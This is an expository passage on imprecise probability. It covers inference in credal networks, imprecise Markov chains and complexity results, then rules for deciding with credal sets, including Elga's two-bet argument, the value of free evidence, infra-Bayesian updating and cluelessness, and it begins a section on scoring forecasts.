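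In an ordinary Bayesian network, where every local model is precise, the probability of a complete list of values is the product of the local probabilities. The distributions in a credal network under epistemic irrelevance generally don't satisfy this rule, but their bounds satisfy a similar one. The lower probability of a complete list is the product of the local lower probabilities, and the upper probability is the product of the local upper probabilities. This gives the figures of $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ and $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ for the machine.

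### Passing messages through a tree

Most uses of a network involve observing some variables and drawing inferences about another. De Cooman and colleagues found an efficient way to do this when the graph is a tree, meaning that it has a single root and every other node has exactly one parent.

Suppose we want the lower expectation of a gamble $g$ on a target variable, given some observations. By the generalised Bayes rule, this is the price $\mu$ at which buying $g$, in a deal that is called off unless the observations occur, has a lower expectation of zero. (If the observations have lower probability zero, the algorithm takes the highest such price, as regular extension does.) For any trial price, the algorithm works from the leaves to the root:

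1. For each observed leaf, find the lower and upper probability of its observed value, given each possible value of its parent. For an unobserved leaf, use 1. These numbers are the leaf's messages to its parent.
2. At each node above, multiply the lower messages from its children together, and do the same with the upper messages. Then take the local lower and upper expectations of these products, given each value of the node's own parent. If the node is observed, count only its observed value.
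3. At the target, multiply $g-\mu$ by the product of the lower messages where it is positive, and by the product of the upper messages where it is negative:

$$\psi(x)=\max\{g(x)-\mu,0\}\prod_c\underline{\pi}_c(x)+\min\{g(x)-\mu,0\}\prod_c\overline{\pi}_c(x).$$

4. Take the local lower expectation of $\psi$, and continue in the same way up the path to the root, using the messages from the other branches.

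Step 3 works because of factorisation. In the worst case, the observations are unlikely where the deal is profitable and likely where it is unprofitable.

The root gives a single number $\rho(\mu)$, which never increases as the price rises. For example, suppose a machine has a fault with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. Each of two sensors gives an alarm with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if there is a fault, and between 0.05 and 0.1 if there is not. Both give an alarm. The products of the lower and upper messages are 0.64 and 0.81 for a fault, and 0.0025 and 0.01 for no fault. For a bet that pays 1 if there is a fault,

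$$\rho(\mu)=0.1\times0.64\,(1-\mu)-0.9\times0.01\,\mu=0.064-0.073\,\mu.$$

This is 0.0056 at a price of 0.8 and −0.0017 at 0.9. It reaches zero at about 0.877, which is the lower probability of a fault. By conjugacy, the upper probability is about 0.988.

Larger trees have no simple formula for $\rho$, so a computer searches for the price by repeated halving, which finds a probability to within 0.001 in about 11 trials. Only the messages between the target and the root depend on the price, so the computer calculates the others just once. If a node above the target has been observed, the computer can also ignore everything beyond it. The total time is proportional to the number of nodes.

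### Information against the direction of the arrows

In a Bayesian network with the graph $X_1\to X_2\to X_3$, someone who knows $X_2$ can ignore $X_3$ when estimating $X_1$. Under epistemic irrelevance, $X_3$ may still matter, because the graph means only that $X_1$ is irrelevant to $X_3$ given $X_2$, and irrelevance is not symmetric.

Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each provide half of a factory's parts. Cracks occur in 6% of A's parts and 2% of B's, and an inspection detects a crack with probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Here $X_1$ is the supplier, $X_2$ is whether the part is cracked, and $X_3$ is the result of the inspection. An engineer cuts open a part and finds a crack. The probability that a part comes from A and is cracked is $\alpha=0.5\times0.06=0.03$, and the corresponding probability for B is $\beta=0.5\times0.02=0.01$, so the cracked part came from A with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)=0.75$.

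She then looks up the inspection result. If its lower and upper probabilities, given a crack, are $\underline{q}$ and $\overline{q}$, the formulas in de Cooman and colleagues' paper give these bounds for supplier A:

$$\underline{r}=\frac{\alpha\,\underline{q}}{\alpha\,\underline{q}+\beta\,\overline{q}},\qquad \overline{r}=\frac{\alpha\,\overline{q}}{\alpha\,\overline{q}+\beta\,\underline{q}}.$$

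| What the engineer knows | Range for the result, given a crack | Probability of supplier A |
|---|---|---|
| The part is cracked | | 0.75 |
| It is cracked and the inspection detected it | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| It is cracked and the inspection missed it | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.64 to 0.83 |

The probability dilates, as it did for the doctor with the lung cancer test, because the inspection may work better on one supplier's parts than on the other's. If the engineer knew that it worked equally well on both, she would learn nothing more about the supplier from the result. She could add that judgement to the model, but the wider range is right if she has no evidence for it. De Cooman and colleagues suggest strengthening the assumptions in this way where dilation is undesirable.

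For Bayesian networks, a rule called d-separation identifies which variables become irrelevant once others are known. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* replaces it with an asymmetric version, AD-separation. A known variable in the middle of a path blocks information only if the next arrow on the path points away from it, towards the variable we want to know about. Knowing about the crack therefore blocks information from the supplier to the inspection, but not from the inspection to the supplier. A known common cause blocks information in both directions, as in a Bayesian network. A common effect also blocks information, unless it or one of its descendants is known.

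AD-separation implies epistemic irrelevance. The proof separates convex sets of gambles with a plane, so it does not need the graphoid rules that epistemic irrelevance violates.

The direction of an arrow therefore matters more than in a Bayesian network, where $X_1\to X_2\to X_3$ and $X_1\leftarrow X_2\leftarrow X_3$ represent the same independence assumptions. Under epistemic irrelevance, the two graphs represent different assumptions.

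### Running a chain backwards

Direction also complicates inferring a chain's past from its present. An ordinary Markov chain is reversible if, in its long-run state, it has the same statistics forwards and backwards. Every two-state chain that settles into a unique long-run distribution is reversible. If the machine's transition probabilities were fixed and known, then given that it is working today, it would be as likely to have been under repair yesterday as to be under repair tomorrow.

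Škulj shows that this fails for imprecise chains, even under strong independence. In the long run, the probability that the machine is under repair lies between 1/6 and 0.4. If the machine is working today, Bayes's rule gives a probability between 0.06 and 0.29 that it was under repair yesterday, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 that it will be under repair tomorrow. If it is under repair today, the probability that it was working yesterday is between 0.18 and 0.67, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 that it will be working tomorrow.

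If we use these wider ranges as the transition probabilities of an ordinary imprecise chain that runs backwards, we lose information. The reversed chain allows combinations of today's and yesterday's probabilities that the original chain excluded. Its long-run probability of repair lies between 0.09 and 0.63, even though reading the machine's records in the opposite order cannot change how often it is under repair.

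Škulj solves this by describing the chain with a set of joint distributions for two successive states. We can write each joint distribution as a table with a row for the first state and a column for the second, and reverse time by swapping rows and columns. The chain is reversible exactly when this swap leaves the set unchanged. Any stationary chain in this form has a smallest reversible extension, which adds the swapped version of every table. Škulj leaves epistemic irrelevance for future work, because the method reverses each precise chain separately and relies on each being a Markov chain. Under epistemic irrelevance, transition probabilities can depend on the whole history, so most of the processes in the set are not Markov chains.

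### How hard are the calculations?

Trees are easier to work with under epistemic irrelevance than under strong independence, even though a network under strong independence is just a set of Bayesian networks with the same graph. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) compares how hard it is to find exact bounds under the two assumptions. It separates problems that can be solved in polynomial time from those that are NP-hard, which no known algorithm solves in polynomial time. A polytree is a graph with at most one route between any two nodes, in which a node can have several parents. In a hidden Markov model, each state in a chain produces an observation, and only the observations are seen.

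| Graph | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, for the latest state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General graph | Harder still | Harder still |

Trees are difficult under strong independence because each unknown probability must have the same value wherever it matters. The inspection, for instance, must detect cracks equally well in both suppliers' parts. The value that gives the lowest result for one supplier may give the highest for the other, so we cannot choose each probability separately. Epistemic irrelevance lets us do so, which allows the algorithm to work from leaf to root.

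Mauá and colleagues prove that computing exact bounds in these trees is hard by relating it to the old puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. They build a tree in which minimising an expectation sets certain probabilities to their lowest or highest values, and each of these choices puts a number in one of the groups. One can then tell from the exact bound whether an equal split exists, so a fast algorithm for these trees would also solve the puzzle quickly.

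*Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* had already shown that inference in polytrees is NP-hard under strong independence. Mauá and colleagues extend this result to epistemic irrelevance using a special case where both notions give the same bounds for any variable that has parents. In this case, every variable without parents is vacuous, all the others are precise, and there are no observations.

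Inference is not always easier under epistemic irrelevance than under strong independence. When every variable is binary, the 2U algorithm solves polytrees in polynomial time under strong independence, but Mauá and colleagues knew of no equivalent for epistemic irrelevance.

For general graphs, *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* expresses each lower expectation as a linear program. The program's size grows exponentially with the number of variables, so on its own it works only for small networks. A large problem can be broken into small ones by discarding parts of the graph that cannot affect the answer and removing the last variables first, as in a chain.

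One example is a simplified model of ripening Camembert. The concentrations of yeast and lactose at each time step depend on both concentrations and the temperature at the previous time step, so the graph is not a tree. Earlier researchers had used random sampling to approximate the bounds under strong independence, because they had no exact algorithm. Under epistemic irrelevance, one can work backwards from the final concentrations, solving small linear programs for two variables at each time step. This gives exact bounds, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of time steps.

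### How much precision does irrelevance cost?

Epistemic irrelevance is the weaker assumption, so its intervals always contain those for strong independence. De Cooman and colleagues considered using their algorithm as a quick, safe approximation when strong independence is the right assumption but exact calculation is too slow. To test this, they generated chains of 5 to 100 binary variables with random local models. They observed only the last variable and calculated the probability interval for the first, averaging over 200 simulations.

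The intervals under epistemic irrelevance were about 0.3 wider on average, and for chains with more than ten variables the difference hardly depended on length. It was similar in short chains of three-valued variables. A probability interval can be at most 1 wide, so this is a large loss of precision, and de Cooman and colleagues concede that the approximation could be "quite crude".

However, the test used the least favourable direction, since the information travelled against all the arrows. When it travels with the arrows, the two notions give the same intervals. Random local models may also be less precise than the ones people would use in practice.

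The wider bounds under epistemic irrelevance can change a decision. Mauá and colleagues describe a four-variable network in which the lower probability of an event, given an observation, is 4/7 under strong independence but 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance. Only strong independence would justify betting on the event at even odds. Approximations between the two may be possible, and *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) explores another cautious method for chains.

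### Reading Dante

De Cooman and colleagues also tried their algorithm on text from the first two cantos of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, after corrupting some of the letters to imitate scanner errors. They treated the true text as the hidden chain of a hidden Markov model and the corrupted text as the observations, and used the algorithm to identify the latest true letter from the observations so far.

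They estimated the local probabilities by counting letters, pairs of successive letters, and scanning errors. One version of the model was precise. The other used the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s=2$, and so had wide intervals for combinations that were rare in the text. The precise model always returned the most probable letter. The imprecise model used a rule called maximality, which rejects a letter only if some other letter is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. It could therefore return several letters. The results for 7,743 characters were:

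| | Number of characters | Precise model correct | Imprecise model's answer included the right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise model returned one letter | 7,369 | 95.43% | 95.43% |
| Imprecise model returned several letters | 374 | 64.97% | 93.58% |
| All characters | 7,743 | 93.96% | 95.34% |

When the imprecise model returned several letters, it returned an average of about 3 of the 21 letters in the Italian alphabet. Each calculation took less than a second.

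The two models were equally accurate on the first row because they gave the same answers. De Cooman and colleagues had chosen the precise model so that its letter was always among those the imprecise model returned. The benefit of the imprecise model was therefore that it identified doubtful letters. The 374 doubtful characters were less than 5% of the total but accounted for 131 of the precise model's 468 errors, or 28%.

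This is useful to someone who can check doubtful letters by eye, but the experiment does not show that the warnings required an imprecise model. A precise model can also give warnings, for example whenever its most probable letter has a probability below some threshold, and De Cooman and colleagues did not report how well that would have worked.

The experiment is also not evidence for epistemic irrelevance over strong independence. Mauá and colleagues prove that the two give the same bounds for the latest state of a hidden Markov model, so strong independence would have produced the same letters. The experiment tests imprecise local probabilities and the speed of the algorithm. A test of epistemic irrelevance would need a task that uses later observations to infer earlier states, such as correcting a letter after reading the rest of the word.

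## Choosing with lower and upper expectations

A program that corrects scanned text can return three possible letters for a reader to choose from, but someone placing a bet or building a flood wall must choose one option, even if different options are best under different distributions in their credal set. A Bayesian would choose the option with the highest expectation. There are several ways to extend this rule to credal sets, and they lead to different choices.

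### Five rules

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A person can have a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a sure 0.45. Each bet has a lower expectation of 0.3 and an upper expectation of 0.7. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines five rules for such choices:

| Rule | An option is permissible if | Permissible here |
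|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | no other option has a higher lower expectation | The sure 0.45 |
| Γ-maximax | no other option has a higher upper expectation | Either bet |
| E-admissibility | at least one distribution gives it the highest expectation of all the options | Either bet |
| Maximality | no other option has a higher expectation under every distribution | All three |
| Interval dominance | no other option's lower expectation is above its upper expectation | All three |

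(Γ is a common symbol for a set of priors.) With a single distribution, all five rules reduce to maximising expectation.

Maximin selects the sure payment, although the payment does not have the highest expectation under any distribution in the set. Whatever the probability of heads, one of the two bets wins with probability at least 1/2, so its expectation is higher than the payment's 0.45. Maximality still permits the payment because that rule compares options two at a time. The payment is better than the bet on heads if heads has a probability below 0.45, and better than the bet on tails if heads has a probability above 0.55. E-admissibility rules the payment out because it is not better than both bets under any single distribution.

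If the person can also toss a fair coin to decide which side to bet on, they have an option worth 0.5 under every distribution, so maximin and maximality both reject the sure 0.45. But adding such mixtures does not always make the rules agree. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if a credal set does not include its boundary, comparing options in pairs can still fail to identify those that are best under some distribution in the set.

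Interval dominance is the most permissive of the five rules. Suppose someone also offers the same bet on heads with a fee of 0.1. This second bet is worse than the original however the coin lands, but its upper expectation is 0.6, so interval dominance allows it. Chandler proves that the other four rules reject any option that is certain to do worse than another available option.

Levi defends E-admissibility and uses further tests, based on the person's values, to choose among the options that pass. Walley favours maximality. A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz ranks options by a weighted average of their lower and upper expectations. In the coin example, someone using this rule takes the sure 0.45 if they give the lower expectation a weight above 0.625, and otherwise bets.

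### The axioms behind maximin

Maximin may look like plain pessimism, but Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it in 1989 from axioms about preference. Their gambles pay in lottery tickets, so that people can mix two gambles in any proportion. The axioms are:

1. The person can rank any two gambles, and the ranking is transitive.
2. If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixtures of $f$ and $h$ are better than $g$ and others are worse.
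3. A gamble that pays at least as well in every outcome is at least as good.
4. The person is not indifferent between all gambles.
5. Mixing two gambles with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, does not change which is better (certainty independence).
6. If two gambles are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person is a maximin chooser for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, and that set is unique.

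Expected utility theory has a stronger version of the fifth axiom, which allows mixing with any gamble. The bent coin shows why maximin needs the weaker version. The bets on heads and tails each have a lower expectation of 0.3, so they are equally good. Mixing the bet on heads half and half with the bet on tails gives a sure 0.5, while mixing the bet on tails with itself leaves it unchanged. The first mixture is better because the two bets hedge each other. The axioms have much in common with those for coherent lower expectations, where superadditivity corresponds to uncertainty aversion.

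The first axiom is completeness, which Kaplan and Joyce reject, so someone who adopts credal sets because they think preferences may be incomplete cannot use this theorem to justify maximin. The theorem also doesn't separate belief from caution, because people with different beliefs can make the same choices. For example, a Hurwicz chooser who thinks the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, and gives the lower expectation a weight of 0.75, ranks every gamble on the coin exactly as a maximin chooser with the range 0.4 to 0.6 does.

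### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with a credal set is acceptable. A person hears that they will receive offers of two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses 10 if $H$ is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if $H$ is true and loses 10 if it is false. The person values money linearly and won't change their mind about $H$ in between. Accepting both bets gains 5 for certain. The argument runs as follows:

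1. It is irrational to reject both bets in these circumstances, because accepting both would leave the person 5 better off whatever happens.
2. If rational people can have imprecise probabilities, there must be an acceptable rule for how those probabilities constrain choice.
3. An acceptable rule cannot permit the person to reject both bets.
4. It cannot fix exact betting prices, because if the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, it is also too thin to justify an exact price.
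5. It cannot make the choice about bet B depend on an earlier choice that affects nothing the person cares about.
6. No rule meets all these conditions, so rational people have precise probabilities.

A Bayesian who gives $H$ probability $x$ values bet A alone at $15-25x$ and bet B alone at $25x-10$. The first is positive when $x$ is below 0.6 and the second when $x$ is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking.

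The fourth condition excludes rules such as betting according to the midpoint of one's interval. The fifth excludes several ways of linking the two choices. One proposal is that rejecting bet A narrows a person's interval for $H$ from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, so that they would go on to accept bet B. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, though their choice of clothing is no evidence about the weather. Another proposal is that a person who rejects bet A should plan to accept bet B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has rejected bet A, accepting or rejecting bet B has the same consequences as if she had never been offered bet A, so he thinks the same choices must be rational in both cases.

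Elga asks the reader to accept the first premise without further argument. It seems to follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option that is certain to do worse than another. But as Chandler points out, the person decides about A first and about B later, so they never choose between rejecting both bets and accepting both. If they could commit in advance to one of the four possible combinations, then maximin, maximax, E-admissibility and maximality would all exclude rejecting both.

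### Looking ahead

Sahlin and Weirich (2014), in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin against Elga, and Chandler gives a related defence. Both rely on the person foreseeing their own later choice. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the reply for someone whose probability for $H$ lies between 0.1 and 0.8:

| Choice about bet A | Choice about bet B | Lower expectation of the total |
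|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 5 |
| Accept | Reject | −5 |
| Reject | Accept | −7.5 |
| Reject | Reject | 0 |

A maximin chooser who has accepted bet A will also accept bet B, because 5 is more than −5. If they have rejected bet A, they will reject bet B too. Knowing this, they accept bet A, because they are in effect choosing between 5 and 0. A maximax chooser with the same range would accept bet A and reject bet B, so they would also avoid rejecting both.

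Mahtani also explains why the objection about Sally does not apply to this reply. Someone who has accepted bet A is in a different position from someone offered only bet B, because adding bet B to bet A guarantees a profit, while taking bet B alone adds a risk. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his argument does not work against maximin.

The same reply does not work for the permissive rules, which leave the later choice open. Suppose the person thinks they are equally likely to accept or reject bet B, whatever they do about bet A. If $H$ has probability 0.8, rejecting bet A has an expectation of 5 and accepting it has an expectation of 0, so E-admissibility permits rejecting bet A. They may then reject bet B too, because its expectation is −7.5 if $H$ has probability 0.1. Chandler weakens Elga's first premise so that it applies only to people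 who know that they will choose rationally, keep the same beliefs about $H$ and remember their earlier choice. He proves that maximin satisfies the weaker principle for every interval, while E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend the permissive rules by denying the first premise. They think a rule may permit rejecting both bets as long as it does not require it. They add that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that there are no incommensurable goods, which is too strong a conclusion. For instance, someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine might turn down a place at a conservatoire and later turn down a medical school place better than the one they once held. Each decision may be reasonable even though a different sequence would have left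 them better off.

Sarah Moss explains people's conflicting intuitions about Elga's case by comparing it to a moral dilemma. A person torn between two duties may act on one today and the other tomorrow because they have changed their mind. Similarly, someone may reject bet A because $H$ seems likely, then come to doubt $H$ and reject bet B. The change of mind makes their behaviour easier to understand, but Elga stipulated that the person in his case does not change their mind about $H$. The reply therefore depends on distinguishing a change of belief from a change in which permitted distribution the person acts on.

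Mahtani objects to any reply that relies on foresight. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, and so cannot work out in advance what they will do about bet B. This is a serious problem for someone with no settled rule, but less serious for someone who knows that they follow maximin. After accepting bet A, they will accept bet B as long as their upper probability for $H$ is above 0.4, so they can predict their choice without knowing the exact limits of their probabilities.

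Elga's argument therefore counts against the permissive rules, at least for those who share his intuition about the first premise. It does not show that rational people must have precise probabilities, because maximin is a rule for imprecise ones. But maximin has a different problem when the person can learn something between choices.

### Paying not to know

Good's theorem applies to a person with a single distribution who can observe something for free before choosing. They can wait for the result $B$ and take whichever option $f$ is then best, or choose now. Waiting is never worse:

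$$\sum_B p(B)\max_f E_p(f\mid B)\ \ge\ \max_f \sum_B p(B)\,E_p(f\mid B)=\max_f E_p(f).$$

The inequality holds because someone who waits can still take the same option whatever they learn. Molinari (2023) states in *Trust the Evidence* that it is therefore never admissible for such a person to pay to avoid free evidence.

For a maximin chooser, this can fail when an interval dilates. In White's painted coin example, suppose $X$ has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Seeing the coin then widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to that same range, whichever side faces up. Suppose the person can choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.45. If they choose without looking, the bet is worth exactly 0.5, so they take it. If they look first, its lower expectation falls to 0.1, so they take the 0.45. Looking therefore reduces the value of their position from 0.5 to 0.45, and because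 they can foresee this, they would pay up to 0.05 not to look.

The information does harm only because the person will not ignore it. Before looking, they would prefer to bet on heads whatever they see, which is worth 0.5. The lower expectation of betting on heads only if "X" faces up, and otherwise taking the 0.45, is only 0.275. But once they look, they will abandon the better plan. This supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that people with Ellsberg's preferences may avoid free information, at least for those who choose by maximin and update in the usual way.

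Under E-admissibility or maximality, both options are permissible after the person looks, so whether they should pay to avoid looking depends on which option they expect to choose. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories. They prefer theories that merely permit people to avoid free evidence to theories, like maximin, that sometimes require it.

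So maximin does better with Elga's bets and the permissive rules do better here. Everyone with a coherent credal set also values evidence in a weaker sense. Molinari proves that they defer to their better-informed selves, under a definition of deference that does not involve paying for information. In the coin example, the person who has looked would buy the bet on heads only at prices up to 0.1. The person who has not looked would buy it at those prices too, but this gives them no reason to look.

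### Keeping maximin consistent over time

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition in 2003 under which a maximin chooser never wants to abandon a plan. A credal set is rectangular, for a given observation, if one can take the probabilities of the results from one member, and the conditional distribution after each result from any other members, and always get another member of the set:

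$$\sum_B p(B)\,q_B(\cdot\mid B)\in\mathcal{M}\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q_B \text{ in } \mathcal{M}.$$

The worst case can then be worked out one stage at a time, as in the formula for irrelevance in one direction:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\underline{E}\big(\underline{E}(f\mid B)\big).$$

An option that is best after every result is therefore also best beforehand, and free information does no harm.

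The credal set for the painted coin does not meet this condition. One of its distributions gives heads a probability of 0.9 if "X" faces up, and another gives heads 0.9 if "not X" does. A rectangular set containing both would also have to contain a combination of them that gives heads 0.9 in either case, and so 0.9 overall. It would likewise have to contain a distribution that gives heads 0.1 overall. With such a set, the person would take the sure 0.45 from the start and have no reason to avoid looking, but only because the set no longer reflects their knowledge that the coin is fair.

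Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the person will observe. If they were going to learn whether $X$ is true instead of seeing the coin, the original set would be rectangular, because heads has probability 1/2 given either answer. The condition suits someone who knows in advance what they will learn and in what order. It is harder to accept as a requirement on belief, because a person's opinion about the coin should not depend on whether they are going to see the coin or learn about $X$.

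Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel keep the original credal set and change the update. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, comes from research on learning agents in AI and uses maximin. When the person learns $B$, they take account of the payoff $g$ that their plan would have given them if $B$ had not happened. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and $I_B$ equal to 1 if $B$ happens and 0 otherwise, the updated value of an option $f$ is

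$$\underline{E}_g(f\mid B)=\frac{\underline{E}\big(I_B f+(1-I_B)g\big)-\underline{E}\big((1-I_B)g\big)}{\underline{E}\big(I_B+(1-I_B)g\big)-\underline{E}\big((1-I_B)g\big)}.$$

Only the first term depends on $f$, and it is the original value of the whole plan. The person therefore ranks their options after learning $B$ just as they would have ranked the corresponding plans beforehand. The other terms rescale the result so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1.

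Suppose the person planned to bet on heads whatever they saw, and "X" faces up. The updated value of the bet is $(0.5-0.05)/(0.55-0.05)=0.9$, while the sure payment is still worth 0.45, so they carry out the plan and have no reason to pay to avoid looking. If they had instead planned to take the 0.45 when "not X" faced up, the updated value of the bet would be 0.1. The bet is worth more under the first plan because it still hedges the bet they would have made if the coin had landed the other way.

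The formula also includes two earlier rules as special cases, Dempster's rule when $g$ is 1 and the geometric rule when $g$ is 0. Both exposed the prisoner Ann to a sure loss because they fix $g$ without regard to what she would actually have received.

Elga's objection about Sally also applies here. Two people with the same credal set, evidence and options may have to choose differently because they planned differently for an event that did not happen. This is easier to accept for someone who designs a policy or program in advance and wants it to do well across all the situations that may arise. A person who has already seen the coin may reasonably ask why a bet that nobody can now make should affect the bet they are now offered.

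### How much do the permissive rules allow?

Jon Williamson objects that people with imprecise probabilities will be unable to decide between incomparable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason for using credal sets was to represent such incomparability. That is a fair reply about belief, but people responsible for public safety also want to know how many options the theory would leave them.

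Bradley gives flood defences as an example, because engineers have to design them before anyone knows how often floods will happen. Suppose the probability of a serious flood in a town in the next 50 years is between 0.1 and 0.6, and the town wants to keep its expected loss low. The figures below are invented and are in millions.

| Option | Cost | Damage if there is a flood | Expected loss at 0.1 | Expected loss at 0.6 |
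|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Temporary barriers | 12 | 45 | 16.5 | 39 |
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 14 | 34 |
| Medium wall | 20 | 22 | 22.2 | 33.2 |
| High wall | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Maximin selects the high wall, and maximax selects doing nothing. Interval dominance permits all five options. Maximality rejects only the barriers, which always cost more and protect less than the low wall. E-admissibility also rejects the medium wall, because for every probability of a flood some other option is better. It still permits the town to do nothing, build a low wall or build a high one.

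Although the charge seems right so far, the town can learn a good deal by finding the probabilities at which its best option changes. Doing nothing is best if the probability is below 1/6, the low wall if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the high wall if it is above 1/2. If the engineers can narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.45, both E-admissibility and maximality leave only the low wall. That range is still wide, but narrowing it further would not change the decision. The number of permissible options depends on whether the credal set crosses these thresholds, so the town can direct its research at finding out which side of them the probability is on.

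If the engineers cannot narrow the range, the permissive rules give no further help. Maximin does, but the choice it recommends depends heavily on the upper limit. If nobody could set an upper limit below 1, a town using maximin would have to treat the flood as certain and build the high wall at any cost up to 42, even if most of the evidence suggested a flood was unlikely.

Another approach is to look for an option that is never far from the best. For any probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the low wall's expected loss is at most 4 higher than that of the best option. For the high wall the difference can reach 20, and for doing nothing it can reach 30. Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar approach, looking for strategies that do tolerably well across many scenarios. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice should aim at some kind of robustness instead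 of at avoiding ambiguity. He accepts that robust choices depend on context and violate the usual consistency conditions. This can happen when options are compared with the best one, because adding an option can change which is best and so reorder the rest.

Bradley reaches largely negative conclusions about climate decisions. He thinks choosing under such severe uncertainty is bound to be difficult, and that precise probabilities can hide the difficulty by encouraging people to optimise on weak evidence. In the flood example, a planner who settled on a probability of 0.55 would order the high wall and might never notice that 0.45 would have favoured the low one.

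### Cluelessness about the long run

The town only had to consider 50 years and two outcomes. People who want to do the most good, counting everyone who will ever live, face a harder problem. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, an act such as helping someone across a road will have huge and unforeseeable effects, for example by changing who meets whom. But there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing malaria saves lives, for example, but it also affects population growth, incomes and politics, perhaps for centuries.

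Greaves argues that in simple cases the unforeseeable effects cancel out, giving both directions equal weight because we know of no difference between them. De Cooman and Miranda question that step. If the credal set is symmetrical only in their weak sense, the expected difference between two acts can be anywhere in an interval around zero, so the effects don't cancel. Simple cases are therefore harmless only if we have a positive reason for symmetry.

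In complex cases the interval may be very wide. Suppose one charity does 10 units more good than another in the near term, and the expected difference between their long-run effects could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The total difference lies between −990 and 1,010, so E-admissibility and maximality permit a gift to either charity. They would still permit either gift if the near-term advantage doubled to 20. In 2021, Andreas Mogensen used maximality to argue that many of the priorities effective altruists recommend may lack support for this reason.

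Maximin avoids the deadlock, but its advice can depend on lower limits that nobody has the evidence to fix to within about 1%. If each charity's long-run effects have an expectation between −1,000 and 1,000, the charity with the near-term advantage has the better worst case, by 10. But if the lower limit for that charity's long-run effects were −1,011 instead, maximin would favor the other charity.

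A more recent version of the problem, the argument from unawareness, starts from the fact that people have not thought of many of the ways their acts could affect the distant future. Its conclusion is that there is no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any act to another. Adding an "everything else" item to the list of outcomes widens the interval further, because the value of that item is so uncertain. A July 2026 forum post about Elga's paper rejects the argument on the grounds that it relies on imprecise probabilities and that Elga had shown these to be irrational.

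Elga's paper does not establish that much, given his concession about maximin. But his bets do count against E-admissibility and maximality, which are the rules that permit almost any choice when the interval is wide. A Bayesian escapes cluelessness by giving the long-run difference a single expected value. If that value is −40, the person should choose the charity with the smaller near-term benefit, and if it is 3, the charity with the larger one. A single value always yields a recommendation, but both the value and the recommendation are arbitrary when the evidence cannot distinguish −40 from 3.

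## Scoring imprecise forecasts and testing them on data

We can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather, unlike an estimate of a charity's effects over the next thousand years. If credal sets lead to better forecasts, a record of forecasts and outcomes should show it. Testing this requires a way to score intervals, and there are strict limits on how any such score can work.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the best-known score for a single probability. A forecaster who reports the probability $r$ pays a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it does not. If their own probability is $p$, their expected penalty is

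$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The expected penalty is lowest at $r=p$, so forecasters do best by reporting their actual probability. Someone whose probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. A score is strictly proper if the honest report always has a lower expected penalty than any other report.

De Finetti came to prefer scores to betting prices because prices encourage bluffing. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) gives an example in which a bookmaker thinks an event has probability 0.5 but expects the customer to think it is 0.75, and so announces a price of 0.7. Separate buying and selling prices have the same problem. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a bookmaker trading with someone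 who already knows the outcome. The only safe prices are then 0 for buying and 1 for selling, whatever the bookmaker believes.

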